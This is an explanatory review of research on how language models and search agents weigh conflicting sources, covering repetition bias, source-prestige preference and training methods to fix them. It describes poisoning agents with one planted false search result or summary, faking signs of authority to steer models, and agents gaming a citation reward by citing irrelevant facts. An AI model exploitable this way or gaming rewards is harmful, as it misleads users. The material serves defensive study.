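*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, January 2026) isolated the effect of the source by testing 13 open models from four families (Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3) on 7,440 conflicts about invented subjects such as people, buildings and events. Each conflict consisted of two tables that differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and both values were equally plausible. The sources were also invented and included local newspapers, government registries, private individuals and social media users with names such as @GrantedMortal7505. Apart from the order of the tables, only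 the type of source could guide a model's choice.

The researchers asked each model to choose between values A and B and read off the probability it gave to each answer, scaled so that the two add up to 1. They then measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of A:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

For example, suppose table A gives 5,000 nurses and table B gives 50,000. With no sources named, the model gives A a probability of 55%, perhaps because A comes first. When A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, the probability rises to 70%. The source preference is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points in favour of the agency. Without the subtraction, the score would count any preference for the first table as a preference for the agency. The final score averages the source preference over all the conflicts,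 with the tables in both orders.

Every model preferred a value with a source to one without. Overall, the models trusted government sources most, then newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. Of the 13 models, 11 ranked both government sources and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also favored newspapers with more readers and social media users with more followers. An academic title helped an individual only slightly. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose a value in most cases, although they had too little information to settle the conflict.

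This order can't help a model choose between the nurses' paper and the press release, because the experiment didn't include journals, universities or digests.

### Saying it twice

The models' order of preference among sources didn't hold when information was repeated. Schuster and colleagues paired one government table with a conflicting version from social media, which they presented in three ways.

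| What the model saw from social media | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points |
| The same user's table twice | 30.0 points |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media version. In the third, the models stayed with the government.

The models gave a lot of extra weight to the pasted copy and very little to a second, independent source, so they were evidently responding to repeated text. A careful reader would give extra weight only to the independent source. People have a similar weakness, the illusory truth effect, in which a claim seems more accurate when they see it again.

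This matters whenever many sites copy one press release. If five news sites print "coffee may cut nurses' risk of heart disease", the model reads that sentence five times and the paper's "associated with" once. The model's input then resembles the first row of the table. A search system could bring it closer to the last row by grouping the copies before the model reads them, so that the text appears once with five publishers' names above it. Schuster and colleagues warn that removing duplicates from real web pages is harder than in their experiment, and that a system should consider the source when doing so. Otherwise it might keep a blog's copy and delete the original. The repeated tables in their experiment were also identical word for word, so five reworded stories could have a smaller effect.

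Telling models to consider the sources' credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) worked better.

Some models may be less vulnerable to repetition. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, showed four models a simulated news feed in which some claims were repeated. Gemma 3 4B rated the repeated claims as truer. Qwen2.5 7B rated them higher on every quality, not just truth, and Llama 3.1 8B rated them only slightly truer. GPT-5-nano, the only closed model of the four, didn't rate them as truer and was mildly sceptical of them. The 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* were all open, so a developer using a commercial model can't assume it has the same fault.

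### Ranking sources correctly and then ignoring the ranking

A model that can tell a good source from a bad one may still repeat claims from the bad one. For *The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. The documents imitated an encyclopedia, a newspaper, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site and unsigned rants, and each was labeled accordingly. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, while a short story about a mother waiting to hear from the agency mentions a budget of $9.5 billion.

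Each model received these documents among irrelevant web pages, with a warning to disregard untrustworthy sources. It had three tasks:

- Ignoring a dubious source. Only an unreliable document contains the answer, so the model should reply that it doesn't know.
- Resolving a contradiction. A reliable and an unreliable document give different figures, and the model should use the reliable one.
- Filtering. The model writes a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and should leave out anything that appears only in the unreliable one.

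The table gives the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction. In the second and third tasks, the reliable document was written in the style of *Encyclopedia Britannica*.

| Model | Ignoring | Contradiction | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that such models do better on all three tasks, but their results clearly support this only for contradictions. When the only source was fan fiction, o3 repeated it as often as GPT-4o did. In the filtering task, o3 did worse than GPT-4o with 11 of the 12 pairs of sources. Reasoning models do have a large advantage in resolving contradictions, which is the task most like comparing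 a paper with a news story.

All the models could identify the better sources when asked separately, but they didn't reliably use those judgements when answering. In a test with real news articles, the researchers inserted conflicting details, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt, into a Reuters story and a story from an unreliable site. Gemini often answered that it didn't know. When asked to explain, it typically replied that the Reuters document was more trustworthy, which should have been enough for it to choose the Reuters detail. In another case, Gemini noted in its reasoning that fan fiction is "not a factual source", but still included the story's invented grant programme in its summary.

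This failure may occur because the model misjudges the sources, or because it judges them well enough but doesn't apply that judgment. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models, the newest being GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a named news site gave a certain figure, and asked again. A sensible model should change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one.

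The models hardly distinguished between more and less reliable sites. Given the same question and the same figure, they changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The size of the change correlated very weakly with a site's popularity (0.07) and even more weakly with its reliability (0.03).

When the researchers had the models rate each site first, the ratings correlated moderately well (0.41) with a combined score from several rating organisations. But the changes in the models' answers correlated at only 0.46 with the models' own ratings, whereas a model that fully applied its judgments would come close to 1. Both explanations are therefore partly right. Rating the sites first helped a little, raising the correlation between the changes in answers and actual reliability to 0.09.

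The design may understate how much source quality affects models. Many of the figures were half, double or three times the true value. A model that has already learned the correct figure can reject such errors, however reliable the newspaper. This may also explain why the result differs so much from the clear ranking in *Whose Facts Win?*, where the models had no prior information about the answer and had to choose between two named sources.

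Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict which ones it will follow when they conflict. Schuster and colleagues made 195 comparisons between what models said about two types of source and how they resolved conflicts between them. The stated preference was in the same direction but significantly stronger in 139 cases, and it significantly contradicted the model's behaviour in 38. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) finds a similar gap in agents that write long reports. Its tests used 5,933 pieces of misleading information that models had consistently classified as misleading when asked to check them, yet agents could still adopt the false conclusions in their reports.

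### One false page at the top of the results

In all of these tests except the last, the researchers chose what the model read. An agent that runs its own searches can look for more evidence when something seems wrong. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, March 2026) tested whether agents do so.

The researchers generated four small artificial webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, all about laws, companies and events that don't exist, so models couldn't answer from memory. An agent could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds. The researchers instructed it to be sceptical and to compare several sources. In half of the runs, they added one false article at the top of the first search results and changed nothing else.

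One question is about the maximum fine under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article, headlined "What the Treasury Doesn't Want You to Know About DPALD", cites a study that doesn't exist and puts the fine at $8.7 million. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

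GPT-5's accuracy over all 587 questions fell from 65.1% to 18.2% when the false article was present. It barely searched more, averaging 6.61 tool calls with the article and 6.45 without it. More reading would not always have helped, because in some runs GPT-5 opened five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the false figure.

People did far better. On 50 questions from one of the four webs, they answered 98% correctly without the false article and 93% with it. They used the same search tool and didn't know which searches contained a planted article. The sample is small, and the same people apparently answered each question in both conditions, so finding an answer the first time could have helped them the second time. Shah and Ozgur present the result only as evidence that the questions can be solved, but the difference between 93% and 18% is much too large to dismiss.

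The experiment doesn't show how much the top position mattered, because the researchers never placed the false article lower down. They suspect that models treat a high rank as a sign of strong evidence. If so, an exaggerated headline that closely matches the user's question would rank high and then get extra trust because of its rank.

### A ready-made answer against the records

*DRNoise* (2026), published in July, comes closest to testing the choice between a digest and an original paper. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent must work out the answer from several records. For example, it must combine certificates with delivery logs to find the supplier that held a safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No record names that supplier outright. The researchers then add one short summary that names the wrong supplier.

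Reading a scientific paper often takes similar work. To find out whether coffee protects the heart, a reader has to combine the hazard ratio, the confidence interval and the study design, whereas the digest gives the conclusion in four words.

| Test | Model | Accuracy without the false page | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Web* | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| *Synthetic Web* | o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
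| *Synthetic Web* | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| *DRNoise* | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| *DRNoise* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| *DRNoise* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |

GPT-5.4 stopped searching sooner when the false summary was available, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It found at least one true record in every task, but a complete set in only 16% of tasks, compared with 45% without the summary.

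Four variations on the test show what would have helped. In the baseline run, GPT-5.4 solved 12 of the 100 tasks with the false summary present.

| Change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| A general instruction to verify evidence | 28 |
| A true report that states the correct answer replaces some of the records | 63 |
| An instruction to check summaries against records | 67 |
| All the records and the false summary go straight into the prompt | 91 |

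The last row shows that the model could nearly always reject the summary once it had all the records. This supports giving a model the paper along with the digest, instead of trusting it to look for the paper. The researchers wrote the instruction that produced the 67 knowing exactly what kind of false document the agent would meet, so that result is less encouraging than it looks.

GPT-5.4 often adopted the answer in a false summary, whatever type of document the summary resembled. Of the tasks it had solved without the summary, it adopted the false answer in 84% when the summary looked like a trade magazine's review and in 83% when it looked like an official audit. The share was still 54% when the summary was a hesitant post on an anonymous forum, so a digest wouldn't need a famous name to override the records.

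### Favourite journals and websites

Models also prefer some real publishers to others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested 12 models on pairs of news stories or research papers. The two items in each pair had the same content but named different outlets or journals, and the models had to choose the better one.

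Some of the preferences make sense. When asked to recommend papers for a seminar, models chose the one attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health, but only 19% of the time for computer vision. Other preferences look arbitrary. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given the organisation's name, but 53% when given its X handle. Larger models generally had stronger preferences.

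The researchers also gave the models three real articles, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing, on each of 3,855 news events. When they swapped the outlets' names between the articles, the models' choices shifted with the names. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. Instructions worked better when they told the model what to look for. In a shopping task, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price. Similarly, telling a model to "compare each claim with the study's results" might work better than telling it "don't be swayed by famous journals", though Khan and colleagues didn't test this.

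None of the 12 models was a leading model even when the paper came out. Choosing the better of two identical papers is also a strange task, and preferring a respected journal does no harm when the content is the same.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) showed, with newer models including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, that a model's preference for certain websites can do harm when the content differs. Twelve models ran real web searches for products, hotels and scholarly works. The researchers first identified which websites each model favoured among results that met the same requirements. They then examined pairs in which one result met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and the model chose only one of the two.

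| Where the results came from | How often the model chose the worse result (median) |
|---|---|
| Worse from a favoured site, better from a disfavoured one | 68% |
| Both from neutral sites | 19% |
| Worse from a disfavoured site, better from a favoured one | 2% |

Unmeasured differences between the pages could explain some of this. To rule that out, the researchers swapped the site names on pairs of results and left the text unchanged. In the scholarly searches, a result was 9 to 21 points more likely to be chosen under a favoured site's name, depending on the model.

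Missing information seems to strengthen the effect. When a shopping page omitted the price, models sometimes treated a favoured shop as cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products weakened the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Similarly, if a search snippet leaves out the study design, a model may treat a study on a respected site as strong, so always supplying the design would leave less room for guessing.

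What a system remembers about its user can also affect which sources it chooses. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026), six models answered questions about the American midterm elections from fixed search results. A stored note that the user liked a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 points. A user who once praised a health newsletter might likewise keep getting answers based on it.

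### Newer models and milder distortions

Most of these findings concern models that their developers have since replaced, and nobody seems to have run the tests on the models released in autumn 2026. The trend so far is not very reassuring. In the tests by Ashkinaze and colleagues, larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sources. Song and colleagues found stronger preferences for particular sites in newer Qwen and Llama models than in older ones. The 2026 models in *DRNoise* started with high accuracy and lost most of it.

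A more important limitation is that the studies of conflicting facts mostly use invented facts or plain falsehoods. If a fine is $2.5 million, it can't also be $8.7 million, so a model that reads both figures can readily notice the conflict. The difference between "associated with" in a paper and "may cut" in its press release is much easier to miss. A model might treat the two sources as agreeing, and would then have no reason to compare their reliability.

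On the other hand, a model may do better with real subjects. Its training data contains nothing about an invented supplier but a great deal about coffee, heart disease and the weaknesses of cohort studies. It could use that information to treat the word "cuts" as doubtful without opening the paper.

*Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on subtler distortions. It tested agents on a search collection with added documents that were entirely true but answered a slightly different question from the agent's. For the coffee question, a comparable page might accurately report that coffee drinkers had fewer strokes. Across 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by 17.3 at most. These losses are much smaller than those in *Synthetic Web* and *DRNoise*, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The results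 show that an entirely true page can still mislead an agent, as happens when a model applies a finding about nurses to everyone.

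## Methods for training models to weigh sources

Models can often tell which sources are better but still fail to act on that knowledge. Developers have tried to correct this with methods ranging from adding a sentence to the prompt to retraining the model with rewards for good evidence. With any of these methods, a model may learn to judge evidence, or it may only learn to trust a label such as "high credibility" that someone else has given a page. Trusting labels won't protect it from exaggerated retellings, because a respected newspaper keeps its label even when its story changes a study's "associated with" to "cuts".

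### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction needs no training data, and a developer can change it quickly. Anthropic's advice about source quality helped its research agents avoid content farms, and first telling models to look for spin made them less easily swayed by it. Specific instructions seem to work best. In *DRNoise*, telling GPT-5.4 to check summaries against records helped far more than telling it to verify evidence.

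Instructions are less effective against repetition. Schuster and colleagues told models to disregard it, but this usually wasn't enough to restore the models' original order of preference among sources.

A developer can also label each document's credibility in the prompt. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, labeled documents as having high, medium or low credibility and concluded that models make little use of such labels unless trained to. That conclusion seems too strong for the 2023 version of ChatGPT they tested, whose scores rose by 3 to 18 points on six of seven question sets when the labels were added. Results for smaller open models were mixed. LLaMA-2-7B did worse on three of the sets, falling from 31% to 18% on one of them.

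ChatGPT did better still when the prompt also told it to analyse the content and credibility of each document. On questions about recent news, its score rose from 67% with labels alone to 81%. Current models follow instructions much better than the models tested, so they may also make better use of labels. But putting labels in the prompt doesn't train a model to judge whether they are right.

### Reranking by type of source

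A reranker can apply a rule about sources before the model reads anything. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed reliability score, λ, for its type of source:

score = similarity × λ

The values of λ were set by judgment: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

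Suppose a statistician's careful blog post about the nurses' study has a similarity of 0.90 to the user's question and the paper has a similarity of 0.60 (both figures are invented). The formula gives the post 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 and the paper 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, so the paper now ranks above the post. A blog post has to be 1.9 times as similar as a paper to score the same. The order changes again when the search also returns the news story and the press release, which would presumably count as an organisation's report.

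| Page | Similarity | λ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| News story: "Coffee cuts people's risk" | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| The nurses' paper | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Press release: "may cut nurses' risk" | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Statistician's blog post | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The formula ranks the most exaggerated page first and the careful blog post last. It also ranks the news story above the press release the reporter worked from, although the story contains no more evidence and is worded less cautiously.

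The researchers tested the formula on 120 health documents and ten questions. For each question, the system took the 15 most similar documents, reordered them and kept five. The share of on-topic documents among those five rose from 48% to 72%. Since λ does not measure a document's topic, the on-topic documents in this collection must have come mostly from highly rated types of source, which may not be true of other collections.

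The formula did little to keep false documents out of the top results. The collection included ten misleading documents, all labelled as AI-generated or written by users. Across the ten questions, they took 16 of the 50 top-five places before reranking and 14 afterwards, and for two questions the number went up. The formula can only push a bad document out of the top five if the 15 candidates include enough better ones.

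Reranking doesn't train the language model. It also treats all papers alike, so a small study in mice gets the same 0.95 as a systematic review.

### Letting sources vouch for each other

A system can instead estimate each source's reliability from how often the source agrees with others. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, RA-RAG. It resembles Google's work on trust scores but uses a language model to read the pages.

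Before the system goes into use, it asks each source a set of factual questions. The model answers from that source's documents alone, or says that it doesn't know. At first all sources have equal votes, and the most popular answer to each question wins. The system then calculates w, the share of a source's answers that matched the winners, and gives the source a new weight

v = N × w − 1

where N is the number of sources. It repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

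One test question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* came back. Of six sources, three give no answer, two give November 2018, and one gives November 2017, which is correct. An ordinary vote would choose 2018. But the two sources for 2018 have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which give them weights of 0.56 and 0.92, or 1.48 together. The source for 2017 has a reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the weighted vote chooses 2017.

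Querying every source is slow, so RA-RAG queries sources in order of reliability, starting with the most reliable, and stops when four have given an answer. With 1,000 simulated sources, this used 99% fewer tokens than querying them all, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Using the four most reliable sources without checking that they covered the question gave an accuracy of 68.9%, so coverage evidently matters as well as reliability.

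Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on two politicians and a breaking-news account on X, checking their claims against Google News.

| Source | Claims | Estimated share true | Actual share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| Account on X | 244 | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates are close, but the politicians' claims all came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site. Google News may have returned articles reporting PolitiFact's verdicts, which would have made the task much easier. The researchers acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where few other sources cover the same claims. Newly published papers are an extreme case, because their claims may not appear anywhere else yet.

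Copied stories can mislead this method too. If five news sites reprint "coffee cuts heart disease" and the original paper contradicts it, the method accepts the more common claim and rates the paper as less reliable.

Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, measure agreement without asking any questions. Their system turns each retrieved document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far apart the embeddings are. It assumes that somewhere among them lies an ideal true document. If d(A, B) is the average squared distance between documents A and B, then for any three documents the distance from A to the true one is

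½ × [d(A, B) + d(A, C) − d(B, C)]

and A's credibility is 1 divided by that distance.

Suppose A is the nurses' paper, B the press release and C the news story. The two retellings resemble each other, so d(B, C) is 0.2, while the paper is 0.5 from each. The paper's distance from the supposed truth is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2) = 0.4, so its credibility is 2.5. The press release and the news story each have a distance of 0.1 and a credibility of 10. The system would give each retelling four times the credibility of the paper it came from.

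Adila and colleagues say that the method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable, but argue that this is rare. It may be common for findings in the news. Their tests also can't show whether the method detects exaggeration, because they used general knowledge questions and compared the scores of documents that contained the answer with those of documents that didn't. A document that lacks the answer is often off topic rather than exaggerated.

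CrEst uses the scores in one of two ways. When developers can only change the prompt, they label each document as having low, medium or high credibility. They run the model several times, with labels from different embedding programs, and keep the answer most similar to the others. When developers have access to the model's internals, they can change its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word in the input affects the output. The system multiplies the attention weights for a document's words by the document's score, then rescales all the weights to keep their total the same. This reduces the influence of low-scoring documents without relying on labels.

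Labels in the prompt raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on four sets of questions, and changing the attention raised it by 1 to 5 points. Results varied more with Gemma 7B, where labels raised accuracy from 49% to 70% on one set and lowered it from 27% to 23% on another. Changing the attention forces the model to follow the score, so an inaccurate score does more harm.

### Fine-tuning on credibility labels

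Pan and colleagues fine-tuned models to use credibility labels because putting the labels in the prompt didn't work well enough. They started with existing question sets and had a search program sort the documents for each question into high, medium and low credibility. GPT-3.5 then received the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation of the answer that referred to the labels. The models learned to write such explanations. The paper reports about 15,000 training examples, but its appendix lists 27,440, including 12,552 from a set of biomedical research questions.

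The labels have a serious weakness because the search program assigned them by how well a document matched the question. In training, "high credibility" therefore meant "relevant". A digest headed "Does coffee protect your heart?" would have got the top label for that question.

For the tests, the researchers used a better definition. They started with a relevance score from 1 to 3, lowered it if the document was out of date, and then took the lower of that score and the source's rating. In one test, models answered multiple-choice questions about the news from a mixture of real articles and fakes written by language models. Every fake had a low source rating. The table gives the scores when three-quarters of the articles were fake, where guessing would score about 25%.

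| Model | No labels | Labels, no training | Labels and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 18% | 21% | 44% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 20% | 23% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 32% | 61% |

The models were trained on labels based on relevance, but they could also use labels based on the source. Part of the gain came from practice at answering questions. LLaMA-2-7B scored 33% after training on the same questions without labels or explanations.

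Another experiment shows how closely the trained models follow the labels. On questions that require combining several facts, LLaMA-2-7B scored 34% with the search program's labels. When the researchers marked exactly the documents that contained the evidence as credible, it scored 63%. Only the labels had changed, so the model was no better at judging documents itself. Labels that marked the wrong documents as credible would presumably have misled it just as effectively.

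Pan and colleagues also suggest giving higher credibility to documents that match a user's interests, to personalize answers. This would work because the model has no information about what a credibility label is based on. A user who likes a health newsletter could then get answers that treat it as more credible than the original paper.

Labeling suspect documents has an advantage over deleting them. When untrained Mistral 7B received only the documents without a low label, it scored 80% on questions about recent news, close to the trained model's 84%. On a set that requires combining facts from two or more documents, it scored 29%, compared with the trained model's 54%. Some of the deleted documents probably contained part of the answer. A system that isn't sure of its ratings should therefore label doubtful pages rather than delete them.

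### Training away the effect of repetition

Schuster and colleagues used fine-tuning more narrowly, to stop a model from favouring a claim just because it appears twice. They made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They left one copy, the teacher, unchanged and showed it each conflicting claim once. They trained the other, the student, to give the teacher's answer even when one of the claims was repeated.

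For example, suppose a government table gives the number of nurses as 5,000 and a blog gives it as 50,000. The teacher sees each table once and gives 5,000 a probability of 70%. The student sees the blog's table twice and has to give 5,000 the same 70%. Training minimises

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The first part keeps the student from forgetting its original preferences, and the second makes it ignore the repetition.

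The training set contained only 1,500 conflicts, all between newspapers and individuals. The researchers then tested the student model on government sources and social media, which weren't in the training set, using a prompt to consider credibility.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for the government, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no named source | 45.9 to 9.6 points | 29.6 to 21.5 points |
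| Government against social media | 33.2 to 7.2 points | 3.4 to 9.1 points |

The first row gives the study's best-known figures, a 79.2% reduction in the effect of repetition with 72.5% of the original preference kept. The results are averages of seven training runs.

This method comes closer to teaching a principle than the credibility labels do, because copying a claim doesn't add evidence. But it teaches the student to be consistent rather than correct, so if the teacher prefers a famous newspaper to a better-informed blog, training preserves that preference. The student also treated a table that appeared twice under two users' names more like a single table with both names above it. That is sensible for reprints of a press release, but two independent studies of coffee should count for more than one, and nobody has tested whether the student can tell independent studies from reprints.

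It is also unclear whether the training would help with five reworded news stories. The researchers point out that deleting the duplicates would also have worked for the identical tables in the experiment.

### Rewarding good evidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. The method suits search agents because the reward can depend on what they looked up as well as what they answered.

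*Med-R³* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a medical agent for finding strong types of evidence. It uses the evidence hierarchy to train the model that writes the searches, whereas Med-R2 uses it to reorder documents after a search. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, gives each retrieved document an evidence level e, from 1 for the best to 6 for the worst. The quality reward is the average of 7 − e over the retrieved documents. An agent that retrieves one document at level 1 and one at level 6 gets (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5, while one that retrieves two at level 1 gets 6.

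The agent goes through three stages of training on 10,521 medical questions. The first develops its reasoning. The second adds the quality reward and a reward for using retrieved documents. The third rewards only the right format and a correct answer. After all three stages, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.0 on a range of medical tests. It averaged 54.2 without the quality reward and 53.7 without the reward for using retrieved documents. The evidence levels seem to help a little, though the researchers don't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

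The agent probably learns to find documents that DeepSeek-V3 rates highly, for instance by adding "systematic review" to a query. This is useful, but the reward doesn't depend on whether a particular review is sound, or whether the answer states its findings as strongly as the evidence supports. The researchers also warn that using a language model as the judge can pass on that model's biases.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward agents for supporting their claims with citations. Their training questions are puzzles with a short correct answer and several clues. A language model first splits each puzzle into single facts. The agent gets credit for a fact only if its answer names the people or things involved, the pages it cites support the fact, and a chain of other supported facts connects it to the final answer. The reward for an attempt is

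0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (share of facts credited / best share in the group)

where "correct" is 1 or 0. Suppose that two attempts reach the right answer, and that one gets credit for eight of ten facts and the other for four. They receive 1.0 and 0.85. A wrong answer receives nothing, however well the agent cites its sources.

Rewarding only correct answers, as is usual, can make citations worse. On hard search questions that all the agents had solved, the cited pages supported an average of 6.2 of about ten facts before reinforcement learning, 5.3 after training with the usual reward, and 6.6 after training with the citation reward. The larger of the two models, with 30 billion parameters, also answered more of the full set of questions correctly with the citation reward (24.8% compared with 18.9%).

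Agents can learn to earn a reward without doing the intended work. When the researchers stopped checking that the facts formed a chain, agents learned to earn credit for facts unrelated to their answer, and accuracy fell. To keep agents from citing huge numbers of pages, the system counts at most 20.

This reward could make the problem with retellings worse. An agent that can earn full credit by citing the digest for "Coffee protects your heart" has no incentive to open the paper, where it would have to do more work to support a weaker claim.

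### Rewarding independent sources

The most relevant reward so far appeared in October 2026, in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* by Zhao, Hao and colleagues. They first examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had passed a correctness check, but in 33% of them the agent cited several pages that went back to a single origin, such as five news stories based on one press release. In another 12.5%, it overlooked a conflict between the retrieved pages.

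The researchers then trained a reward model, a model that scores another model's output. It runs up to six checks in order and stops at the first failure. The table illustrates its scoring with invented answers about coffee.

| Score | First fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant citation | The answer states the result from memory |
| 2 | Only one source | It cites the nurses' paper alone |
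| 3 | Several pages with one origin | It cites five stories based on the press release |
| 4 | An overlooked conflict | It cites two studies that found a benefit and ignores a third that didn't |
| 5 | A claim that is too broad or too weak, or a conflict not traced to its sources | It says that coffee "cuts" heart disease because two cohort studies agree |
| 6 | Badly weighed evidence | It sides with an old, small study against a recent review |
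| 7 | None | It explains which sources disagree and why the review deserves more weight |

Ordinary answers rarely reach the last checks, so they provide too few examples to learn from. The researchers therefore created 17,477 training examples by taking real questions and search results, adding documents where necessary, and rewriting the answers to contain each kind of fault. Models trained on such examples were 13 to 20 points more accurate than models trained on the same number of natural ones.

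Models can learn the wrong thing from artificial examples. In an early version, a simple rule based on date format, tidy text and short length identified 90.5% of the added documents with no false positives, so a model could have learned to spot those documents instead of weighing the evidence. About 81% of the early answers that weighed evidence badly also used emphatic wording, so a model could have learned to penalise a confident tone. The researchers corrected both problems.

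The reward model, based on Qwen3-4B, gave exactly the right score to 83.9% of 1,160 test answers, up from 38.3% before training. It was least accurate at checking whether a claim was too broad or too weak for sources that agreed, which is the check that would catch "cuts".

The researchers then used the reward model to train Qwen3-8B to write better answers from fixed search results. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers to 512 questions. The average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers that scored 5 or more rose from 19% to 40%. Only 10% got full marks, up from 5%.

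Of these methods, this one comes closest to teaching a model to judge evidence, because the reward depends on where the evidence comes from and how the answer uses it. However, the last check relies on an authority level already assigned to each document and does not test whether the source deserves it. The reward also does not test whether the answer is true, and Zhao and colleagues recommend combining it with a reward that does.

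The scale is also less suited to questions about a single study. If a user asks what the nurses' study found, the best answer may cite only the paper, but that answer scores 2. Adding a news story about the same study raises the score to 3 and doubles the reward, although the story adds no evidence. Developers should use this reward for questions about what is known on a topic and a different one for questions about a single study.

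### Deference to prestige

A model that learns to rely on respected sources will also rely on them when they are wrong, for example when a leading journal's press release exaggerates. Hwang and colleagues similarly object to ratings based on reputation because a source's reputation may not match its reliability and many sources have no reputation.

Training data could correct for this by including cases where a famous source overstates a finding and an obscure one reports it accurately. If labels and accuracy varied independently, a model could not do well by following the labels and would have to compare the claims with the evidence. None of these teams seems to have trained a model on papers paired with their press releases. The Cardiff team's three main samples contain 1,344 releases whose claims people have already compared with the papers. That is close to the 1,500 conflicts that were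 enough to reduce the effect of repetition, though learning to recognise exaggeration is probably harder.

### Sound sources that get no hearing

Source weighting can also exclude small publishers that are right. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried adjusting λ after each question, according to whether a type of source had proved useful. The λ for government pages rose from 0.90 to 0.995. For blogs it stayed at 0.50, because none reached the top five and the system had no evidence of whether they were useful. In such a system, a good blog with a low score would not be read, so its score could not rise.

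Methods based on agreement have a related fault. A specialist who notices that the nurses' questionnaire lumped coffee with tea may be the only person to write about it, so no other source can confirm it. Schuster and colleagues add that powerful interests can capture institutions, and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than official bodies. They think no single ranking of sources is right in every context.

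A system can reduce this drawback by occasionally testing low-rated sources. For each question, it could open one page from such a source, check a claim on it against the original paper, and update the source's rating.

### Forged signs of authority

The more reliably a model follows signs of authority, the more an advertiser or propagandist gains by faking them. For example, a coffee seller can put "peer-reviewed" at the top of a web page or lay out a blog post like a journal article. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave false documents the labels of better sources, their reranker was less effective at keeping them out.

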